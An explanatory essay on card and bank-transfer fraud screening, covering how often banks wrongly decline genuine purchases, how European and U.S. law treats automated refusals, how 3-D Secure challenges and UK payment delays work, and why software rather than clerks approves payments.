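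Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024) reports that customers who experience more than three declines on a card are 2.5 times less likely to use it again. The declines may not be the cause, because these customers may be short of money or have an account problem that makes the card useless.

The bank's C also leaves out most of the customer's loss. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the bank $10 and makes the customer miss the last train, which costs them $50. Counting both losses, the cut-off for a $100 fraud should rise from about 9 percent to 37.5 percent. Approving a purchase with a 20 percent risk of fraud would then be better for the bank and customer combined, but the bank would still save money by declining it.

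### How many genuine purchases do banks refuse?

The best-known estimate comes from a 2015 Javelin study, which found that 15 percent of cardholders had at least one purchase wrongly declined in a year. Javelin put the total at almost $118 billion. American Banker's *Consumers have little patience for false card declines* compares this with about $9 billion in fraud losses, a ratio of 13 to 1.

The comparison is misleading because the $118 billion is the value of the refused purchases, not the amount anyone lost. American Banker notes that many cardholders keep trying other cards until one works. If 51 percent of the refused purchases went through on another card and merchants earned an eighth of the price, as the phone shop does, merchants would have lost about $7 billion in profit. That is less than the fraud losses, although it leaves out future profit from customers who never came back.

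The number of people affected is also uncertain. Javelin's *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* gives 6.7 percent of consumers for 2017, less than half the earlier figure. *Embarrassed at the Point of Sale* (Riley, 2018) cites a survey in which only 12 percent of card users had a card declined for any reason in the past year. In the survey Retail Dive describes, 16 percent of declines were for suspicious activity or fraud. If the same share applied to Riley's 12 percent, about 2 percent of card users had a purchase declined on suspicion of fraud, and some of those purchases may have been fraudulent.

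Companies that sell products or services to reduce wrong declines tend to report larger numbers. Riskified, which screens orders for online merchants, found that 30 percent of people it surveyed had had a purchase wrongly declined, according to The Paypers. Chargebacks911 claims that fraud filters can block 75 times as much genuine revenue as fraud, according to Crowdfund Insider's *False Declines Costing Merchants More than Fraud, Report Claims* (2025).

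The merchants' own views are weak evidence too. The figure in PYMNTS's *43% of Retailers Say False Declines Are a Major Problem for Shoppers* comes from a survey of 300 executives at large online retailers, produced with the payment company Nuvei. The executives gave their opinion of the effect on customers, and the survey did not count refusals. The same study found that 11 percent of online payments at U.S. firms failed, but this figure is for failed payments in general, which can include those from customers with no money in their accounts.

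A cardholder often cannot tell why her bank refused a payment. If she exceeded her credit limit, she may later remember the refusal as a mistaken fraud decline. She may also never learn that the bank correctly stopped a thief from using her card. Transaction records are a more reliable source on declines, though they still count unreported fraud as genuine payments.

*Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* reports raising precision from 11.7 to 41 percent, so the number of genuine purchases flagged for each fraud caught fell from about 7.6 to 1.4. This shows that better features and models can prevent many false alarms, but the figures don't give the share of all genuine purchases that a bank refuses.

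Visa's *Stopping the decline of good transactions* reports that the ratio of false positives at the Latin American issuer using Visa's scoring and rule-writing tools fell by 90 percent by count and 70 percent by amount within eight months of 2019. The case study doesn't give the starting ratio, and it puts the increase in approved spending at 31 basis points (0.31 percent) in one place and 31 percent in another.

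The Federal Reserve and European reports are more independent, but they measure fraud losses, not refusals. A bank could get a better estimate by randomly approving some payments it would otherwise refuse, as Stripe does.

### Whose purchases do banks refuse?

Travelers probably face more false declines because purchases abroad are riskier on average. In the European data, the fraud rate for card payments was about 17 times as high when the other party was outside the European Economic Area as for domestic payments. If a model multiplied the odds of fraud by 17 for such purchases, one with a 1 percent risk at home would have a risk of about 15 percent abroad, and a bank with a 9 percent cut-off would decline it. The same can happen to an immigrant who regularly buys from shops in her country of origin, even if the model does not use nationality.

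A customer's income could affect whether a bank approves a purchase, because a false decline may lead the customer to leave. In a survey of 1,095 U.S. consumers for Aite Group's *Combating False Declines Through Customer Engagement* (2017), people with higher incomes were more inclined to leave their bank after a false decline. A bank might therefore set C at $20 for a wealthy customer and $5 for a poorer one. For a $100 fraud, the cut-offs would be 17 and 5 percent, so the bank would approve a purchase with a 10 percent risk of fraud for the wealthy customer and decline it for the poorer one. The survey does not show that any bank does this.

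Poorer customers could also get higher fraud scores. Hayashi cites research by Routh and Toh that found that financially vulnerable consumers are more likely to experience fraud. If their cards have more fraud, a model may learn to score their genuine purchases as riskier.

This evidence is thin and indirect. It covers fraud rates and customers' reactions, but does not compare how often banks wrongly refuse people of different incomes, places or nationalities. A bank could make that comparison by randomly approving some purchases it would otherwise refuse, but it would need to approve many. If it approved 150 a month and a tenth were by travelers, it would learn about only 15 travelers' purchases.

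### What a refused customer can do

If the issuer declines the $80 payment for the shoes, the customer can use another card, pay in cash, or confirm the purchase with the issuer and try again.

A cardholder whose payment is wrongly declined may never find out why. The response code may be a general refusal, and the cashier may see only the word "declined". Bank staff may be able to tell the cardholder that the purchase looked unusual, but they may not know which features raised the fraud score, especially if the card network calculated it.

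In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive requires a bank that refuses a payment order to notify the customer and, if possible, give the reasons and explain how to correct any factual mistake. A bank could arguably meet this requirement with a brief general reason.

U.S. lenders must give reasons when they reject a credit application. However, Regulation B generally does not treat a refusal to authorize a purchase at the point of sale as an adverse decision that requires reasons. The customer can complain to the bank or a regulator, but an answer that comes weeks later is too late to help her make the purchase.

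### Automated refusals under European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to face fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. The regulation's preamble includes fraud monitoring among the purposes for which a law may authorize such decisions.

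A company that relies on the contract or consent exception to Article 22 must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) expects a law that authorizes automated decisions to provide the same rights. A bank could presumably comply by having a person review the refusal afterwards, since Article 22 does not require the review to happen while the customer waits.

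It is less clear whether Article 22 covers an ordinary card refusal. Being unable to buy shoes for a few minutes may not be significant enough, but a blocked card that leaves a traveler unable to pay for a hotel could be.

The leading judgment on scores, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned a woman who could not get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy, and said its clients made the decisions.

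The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because lenders drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the woman might not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA could claim that it had made no decision and the lender would not know how it had calculated the score.

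The same problem could arise with a card network's fraud score. If a bank declined every purchase that the network scored above 90, a customer could argue that the network had made the decision. Her argument would be weaker if the bank combined the score with its own model and rules. She would also have to show that the decision affected her significantly, which is harder for a declined purchase than for a refused loan.

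In a 2025 case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a company used their data to reach an automated decision. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

Annex III of the EU AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but makes an exception for systems used to detect financial fraud. The act's right to an explanation applies to high-risk systems in that annex, so a customer whose payment a fraud model declines would generally have to rely on the GDPR. Because the exception depends on what a system is used for, a bank that uses the same foundation model for fraud detection and credit scoring, as Revolut does, could face different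 duties for each use.

### Model rules in the United States

In April 2026, U.S. bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends that banks test models before use, have independent experts challenge them, and compare their results with actual outcomes. It also recommends that banks check models they buy from other companies, even if the seller keeps some details secret.

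The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticize a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance is meant to protect banks from bad models and gives customers no right to an explanation or an appeal.

The guidance also does not cover simple if-then rules without a statistical basis. It would probably not apply to an analyst's mistaken rule that refused 63 good customers a day, even though it would apply to the model whose score the rule overrode.

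Generative AI is also excluded. It is unclear whether this exclusion covers a transaction foundation model that learns by predicting the next purchase but produces only a fraud score when a customer pays. According to KPMG (2026), the regulators plan to request information about AI models, including generative ones.

### How much should the bank explain?

Banks keep their reasons for declining purchases secret mainly because thieves could use them too. If a bank explained that it had declined a purchase because it was over $300, a thief could try again with $290. Detailed reasons could also help competitors copy a model that was expensive to build.

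Keeping the reasons for a decline secret makes mistakes harder to correct. If the bank has a customer's old address but tells her only that the purchase "looked unusual," she won't know to update it and may have the same trouble next week. She also can't tell whether the bank treats people like her unfairly. Thieves can still learn a lot without explanations by trying many cards and amounts and seeing which purchases succeed.

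Much of this conflict disappears if the bank waits to explain a refusal until it has verified the customer's identity. The person at the till might be a thief, so the terminal can show the refusal without a reason. Once the customer has logged in to her account or answered security questions, the bank can tell her that the shop's location led to the refusal, without revealing the threshold or the weights. This is riskier after an account takeover, when the person logged in may be the thief. Bank staff could then call a phone number that was on file before the takeover.

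## Would people return if either constraint were lifted?

With more time, banks could have staff review suspicious purchases before answering, but they still wouldn't pay people to approve every purchase. A minute of a clerk's time costs far more than the average fraud loss per payment. Even for suspicious purchases, asking the cardholder is often faster than having an analyst review the purchase.

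### Four combinations of time and volume

| | Few decisions | Many decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Seconds to decide** | A bank with 100 cardholders: staff could not review any purchase properly | Shop purchases at a large bank: software decides all of them |
| **Minutes or days to decide** | Telephone authorization in 1968: clerks approved every purchase above the floor limit | Online orders held before dispatch: staff review some of them |

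If 100 cardholders each use their card 300 times a year, their bank gets about 82 requests a day. One clerk at a time could handle them, but the bank would need someone ready day and night. At $20 an hour, that costs about $175,000 a year, or nearly $6 per purchase, compared with 33 cents at a large bank whose clerks are always busy. The clerk at the small bank would also have at most ten seconds for each answer, which is enough time to glance at the amount and press a button but not to call the cardholder.

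Online shops are limited more by volume than by time. They can review an order until the parcel ships, yet merchants in Visa's survey manually screened only 21 percent of their orders on average. A person is most likely to make every approval decision where both constraints are loose, as in a small online shop whose owner reads each order while packing it.

Extra time alone would not be enough to bring people back. According to the EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), cardholders in the European Economic Area (EEA) made about 111 billion card payments in 2024, and fraud came to €1.3 billion, or about 1.2 cents per payment. One minute of a clerk's time, at the same $20 an hour, costs about 28 euro cents. Clerks who spent a minute on each payment would therefore cost about 24 times as much as they saved, even if they caught every fraud that software now misses.

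Volume is therefore only part of the explanation. A bank with twice as many customers needs twice as many clerks, but it also has roughly twice the income to pay them. The main obstacle is the small amount of money at risk in each purchase.

This obstacle mostly disappears if people review only flagged purchases. In the earlier example, analysts spent $24 to find each fraud, and the average fraud was $160. If they could review flagged purchases before the bank answered, they would prevent the first fraud on a card as well as later ones.

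### When ten seconds is too short for a review

Sanctions checks on bank transfers are a good test of whether time alone keeps people out of payment decisions. European banks must not send money to people whose assets the EU has frozen. Many used to check the names on every transfer against the sanctions lists. This flagged a very large number of payments, most of which turned out to be harmless.

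Banks had time to run these checks on ordinary transfers. An instant transfer has to arrive within ten seconds, and the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) calls it impossible to check flagged payments that quickly. Banks therefore rejected the flagged payments, including the harmless ones.

The banks used the same kind of screening for both types of transfer, so the time limit is the most likely reason for the different outcomes. But the preamble gives no count of rejected payments, and its purpose is to justify a new rule. A sanctions check may also take longer than a fraud check.

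The EU solved the problem for sanctions checks by requiring banks to compare their own customers with EU sanctions lists at least once a day, instead of screening each instant transfer against them. Staff can then investigate a possible match before the customer tries to pay anyone. Banks can't do fraud checks ahead of time in the same way, because they can't know a day ahead that a thief will order a phone with a customer's card.

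### Does the window have to be so short?

One could object that the card networks chose the ten-second limit and could change it. Visa already gives issuers outside Europe 25 seconds for a cash withdrawal, and some terminals wait two minutes for an answer. Online sellers often take hours to ship an order. On this view, people stopped approving purchases because banks, shops and customers prefer speed, and people could take up the task again if those preferences changed.

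The limit is a choice, as the objection says, but a much longer one would be expensive in shops. In a shop with one till and 30 customers an hour, a cashier who takes 90 seconds per customer can serve 40 an hour, so lines stay short. If every approval took an extra minute, the cashier could serve only 24, and after an hour about six people would be waiting. A second cashier at $20 an hour would add 67 cents to the cost of each purchase, twice as much as the bank's clerk would.

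Lines would be less of a problem if the bank held only the riskiest purchases. If it held 1 purchase in 1,000 for ten minutes, this shop would have one such customer every 33 hours, and she could step aside while others paid. The idea has a precedent, since American Express made some customers wait for a human authorizer in the 1980s.

But most of the people standing aside would be honest, since only 14 percent of alerts in the earlier example were fraud. Many of these customers would probably pay with another card and leave, so the bank would lose the sale anyway. A bank also couldn't introduce the wait by itself, because the network would answer in its place after ten seconds.

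Delaying the decision would be easier for orders that are shipped, because the customer isn't standing at a till. The network could let the issuer answer "wait" and give its analyst an hour to review the payment before the shop ships the phone. The shop would have to reserve the phone during that hour, and the customer wouldn't know whether to buy it elsewhere. For these orders, the short time limit seems to exist more for convenience than out of necessity.

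It is hard to say how much delay customers would tolerate, because there seem to be no published measurements of how many people leave a till for each extra minute of waiting. The closest evidence comes from online purchases in which the bank interrupts the customer to ask for confirmation.

### Asking the cardholder

Step-up authentication adds a human check to the purchase, carried out by the cardholder. According to debtman-dev, an anonymous technical blog, a shop using 3-D Secure sends details of the order and the buyer's device through the card network to the issuer's access control server, which determines whether to challenge the buyer. The current version shares more transaction data than the first, which dates from 1999, according to PYMNTS's *What Hath 3D Secure Wrought … in 2025?*

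The shop requests authorization only after the buyer has passed the identity check. The issuer's ten seconds don't start until then, so the buyer can take a minute to find her phone without causing a timeout.

In Europe the law also affects who gets a challenge. Electronic payments generally require strong customer authentication, which means at least two kinds of proof, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint. Contactless and other small payments, repeated payments and payments to merchants the customer has listed as trusted can be exempt. A provider with a low fraud rate can also exempt remote payments of up to €500 that its software rates as low-risk. A provider that uses an exemption is liable if the payment was unauthorized, so it has a reason to skip the check only when it is fairly confident the payment is genuine.

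Because of these exemptions, only 40 percent of electronic card payments in the EEA had strong authentication in 2024, although those payments made up 64 percent of the value. Most in-store payments without strong authentication were contactless. Among remote card payments without it, 29 percent used the low-risk exemption, and merchants initiated 22 percent under an earlier agreement, such as a subscription.

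#### How many people complete the check

Companies rarely publish how long a challenge takes. *The conversion paradox*, Batra and Blujdea's analysis of Stripe's payment data, reports that British customers answer more than 75 percent of challenges in their bank's app, mostly with biometrics such as a fingerprint. Answering this way probably takes several seconds, while waiting for a texted code and typing it in might take half a minute or more.

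Many customers do not finish. Cooke (2026), in *Arcot 2026 Payments Report*, which covers a 3-D Secure service for issuers, gives these figures for February 2026:

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Approved without a challenge | 58.5% of purchases |
| Challenged | 39.1% of purchases |
| Challenges completed successfully | 79.5% of challenges |

About 8 percent of all these purchases therefore failed at the challenge. Those buyers included thieves as well as good customers. Forter (2026), which screens orders for merchants, looked only at customers that merchants had identified as trustworthy. Around one in six of them in Europe failed or abandoned the challenge, as did nearly one in four in Germany and Austria.

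The result is similar in Japan, where authentication became mandatory in April 2025. Batra and Blujdea report that 60 percent of transactions there went through without a challenge and that customers completed 93 percent of purchases on average. If the other 40 percent all faced a challenge and accounted for every incomplete purchase, about 17.5 percent of challenged customers did not finish. The three estimates are close, but they come from companies that sell authentication or fraud services, and each measures something slightly different.

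They also don't isolate the effect of waiting. Stripe's *Shopping cart abandonment when implementing 3D Secure* lists forgotten passwords, technical failures and distrust of an unfamiliar page as other reasons to give up. It also cites an estimate that shoppers abandon over 70 percent of all online carts, so some would have left even without a challenge.

Familiarity with payment checks seems to matter. French issuers challenge customers about twice as often as issuers elsewhere in the EEA, yet Batra and Blujdea found that French customers still complete most purchases. They suggest that people in France are used to confirming payments because the country adopted chip cards with PINs early. In the United States, issuers often took a shop's request for 3-D Secure as a sign of fraud and declined the purchase. The Paypers' *3-D Secure findings highlight missed opportunities for online merchants*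 gives average success rates of 82 percent in Europe and 61 percent in North America.

It is less clear whether customers now face fewer challenges. Cooke reports that the share approved without a challenge rose by 2.8 percentage points in a year, while Ravelin's *3D Secure rates around the world* found that this share fell in the United States, in Europe and worldwide between 2024 and 2025. The two companies' data cover different clients and periods.

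#### Does it reduce fraud?

Within the EEA, card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it in 2024. The benefit of strong authentication for online purchases may be larger, because the payments without it include many small contactless purchases in shops, where fraud is rare. But banks didn't choose at random which payments to check, so the comparison doesn't measure the exact effect of authentication.

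Batra and Blujdea report that the dispute rate in Japan was more than 30 percent lower than a year earlier. They describe these data as early, and there was no comparison group. Some disputes may also have arrived after they counted.

A challenge can be worthwhile even if it drives away some customers. Take the earlier bank, which loses $100 when it approves a fraud and $10 when it turns away a genuine customer. Suppose a challenge stops 90 percent of frauds and one in six genuine customers. If p is the probability of fraud, the average cost of each choice is:

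- Approve: 100p
- Challenge: 10p + 1.67(1 − p)
- Decline: 10(1 − p)

For a purchase with a 25 percent risk of fraud, approving costs $25, declining costs $7.50 and challenging costs $3.75. Challenging is the cheapest choice when the risk is between about 2 and 45 percent. Without challenges, the bank would decline every purchase with a risk above 9 percent. Challenges therefore allow many genuine purchases that the bank would otherwise decline, but they also interrupt some customers whose purchases it would have approved.

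#### Why not ask an analyst?

The cardholder usually knows whether she ordered the phone. An analyst can only infer it from the device, the address and her past purchases, and would often call her anyway. She can answer the same question in the app, without a call.

Asking the customer also avoids the staffing problem. Suppose the illustrative bank sends 2 million of its 23 million purchases a year through 3-D Secure and challenges 39 percent of them. If analysts spent ten minutes on each challenged purchase, the bank would need about 72 full-time people. A customer spends perhaps half a minute answering a challenge, unpaid, and the number of people available to answer grows with the number of customers.

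If Visa gave issuers ten minutes to decide, banks would probably use much of the extra time to challenge more customers rather than to add analysts. Analysts would be most useful when the customer cannot respond or when her answer would be misleading.

Scams are the main example of a misleading answer, because authentication can't establish whether someone is deceiving the payer (Payment Expert, *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn as scams overtake security controls*, 2025). In 2024, manipulation of the payer accounted for about 9 percent of remote card fraud by value, but 74 percent of fraud in credit transfers, which are ordinary payments from one bank account to another.

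### Ten seconds or four days for a bank transfer

Suppose a customer gets a call from someone who claims to work for her bank and tells her to move her savings to a "safe" account. She logs in, enters the details and confirms with her fingerprint, passing every identity check. She doesn't know that her bank never asks customers to do this, but an analyst who called her could tell her.

British law now gives banks time for that call. A bank normally has until the end of the next business day to get a payment to the recipient's bank. Since October 30, 2024, it has been able to delay some payments by up to 72 more hours, according to HM Treasury, the British finance ministry. A suspicious payment ordered on Monday could therefore wait until Friday. The power covers sterling payments within the UK, according to *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment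 Fraud* (Evans and Patel, 2024).

According to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), a bank can delay a payment only if, by the end of the next business day, it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer and needs more time to question the customer or a relevant third party. A high score from the bank's software is therefore not enough on its own. The delay can last no longer than necessary. The rules also cover how the bank tells the payer about the delay and make the bank liable to the payer, according to FIN's *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024).

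The law sensibly allows software to check every payment for warning signs first, and staff to then spend days on the few that look like scams. *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, the UK government's policy note on the draft, describes the purpose of the change as allowing time to contact the customer or third parties. There seems to be no published evaluation of how often banks use the power, how many scams it stops or how many honest payments it delays. The law is therefore evidence that lawmakers wanted people to review flagged payments, but not that the reviews work.

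The EU made nearly the opposite choice. Banks in the euro area have had to offer instant transfers in euros since October 2025. The recipient's bank must make the money available within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order. If the payer's bank gets no confirmation in that time, it must immediately restore the payer's account to what it was before the transfer. The payer's bank can presumably refuse an order it considers fraudulent, but it can't hold an instant transfer while an analyst calls the payer.

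The European Union requires a check before the customer authorizes the payment. Her bank asks the recipient's bank whether the name she entered matches the account number. If the name doesn't match, her bank warns her that the money may go to someone else. If it almost matches, her bank shows her the correct name. Customers can also set a maximum amount for instant transfers.

Like 3-D Secure, this check comes before the ten seconds begin, so the customer can take as long as she likes to consider the warning. But the check helps only if the warning makes her suspicious. A fraudster may tell her to ignore it, or give her the real name of an accomplice who holds the account.

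Faster transfers have not clearly led to proportionately larger losses. In the EBA and ECB data for 2022 to 2024, the value of instant transfers in the EU rose by 74 percent and the value of fraud by 59 percent, so fraud as a share of value fell by about 9 percent. Over the same period, the number of transfers rose by 98 percent and the number of frauds by 175 percent, so the share of transfers that were fraudulent rose by about 39 percent. The figures exclude eight countries, and Italy's are under revision.

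Better software may have offset some of the risk from faster payments. Visa's James Mirfin told PYMNTS that real-time payments leave less time to look for warning signs. He described a British project that scored transfers and compared them with debit card activity, which uncovered mule accounts that criminals use to move stolen money. One sign was a debit card that suddenly became active after long disuse. Visa sells this kind of scoring, so Mirfin is not an independent source, but software could look for such a pattern within ten seconds.

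### Does machine approval depend on being able to reverse payments?

Perhaps people accept quick decisions by software because a card payment can be reversed. If the bank wrongly approves the $400 phone order, the customer can dispute the charge and usually gets her money back. But if it wrongly approves the transfer of her savings, the money may be gone within minutes. The table compares card payments and transfers in the EEA in 2024.

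| | Card payments | Credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment | €36 | €5,370 |
| Average fraudulent payment | €76 | €2,155 |
| Fraud per payment made | 1.2 cents | About 5 cents |
| Share of losses borne by customers | 38% | 85% |

Customers bear a smaller share of the losses on cards than on credit transfers, but reversing a card payment doesn't usually take the money back from the thief. Banks, customers and others reported €1.33 billion in losses from card fraud in 2024, about as much as the fraud itself. For credit transfers, they reported losses of €2.2 billion on €2.5 billion of fraud, so they may have recovered about an eighth. These comparisons are rough, because banks sometimes record a loss in a later year than the fraud. Still, they suggest that cardholders are protected because a merchant or bank pays to compensate them.

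Refunding every victim in full would also cost far less than human approval. Refunds would average 1.2 cents per card payment and about 5 cents per credit transfer, compared with 28 cents for paying a clerk to look at each one. A bank that cared only about the total cost would let software approve both and refund the victims. But these averages don't reflect the harm to a customer who loses her savings and gets no refund.

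Software can also end up making the decision on instant transfers, which are hard to reverse. Machine approval therefore doesn't require reversibility, though reversibility may help explain why people tolerate it. We can't tell how much reversibility matters by comparing transfers with cards, because the average fraudulent transfer is also about 28 times as large as the average card fraud. People might demand more protection for their savings than for a €76 purchase even if both were equally easy to reverse.

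A refund cannot undo some mistakes, such as a wrongful decline that makes a traveler miss the last train. Human approval might not prevent this harm, because a clerk who took ten minutes to approve the payment could also make her miss the train.

If card refunds ended, banks would still have little reason to hire clerks to approve small purchases. Customers would have more reason to ask for spending limits, more frequent identity checks and a delay on large purchases. Lawmakers have added similar protections to bank transfers.
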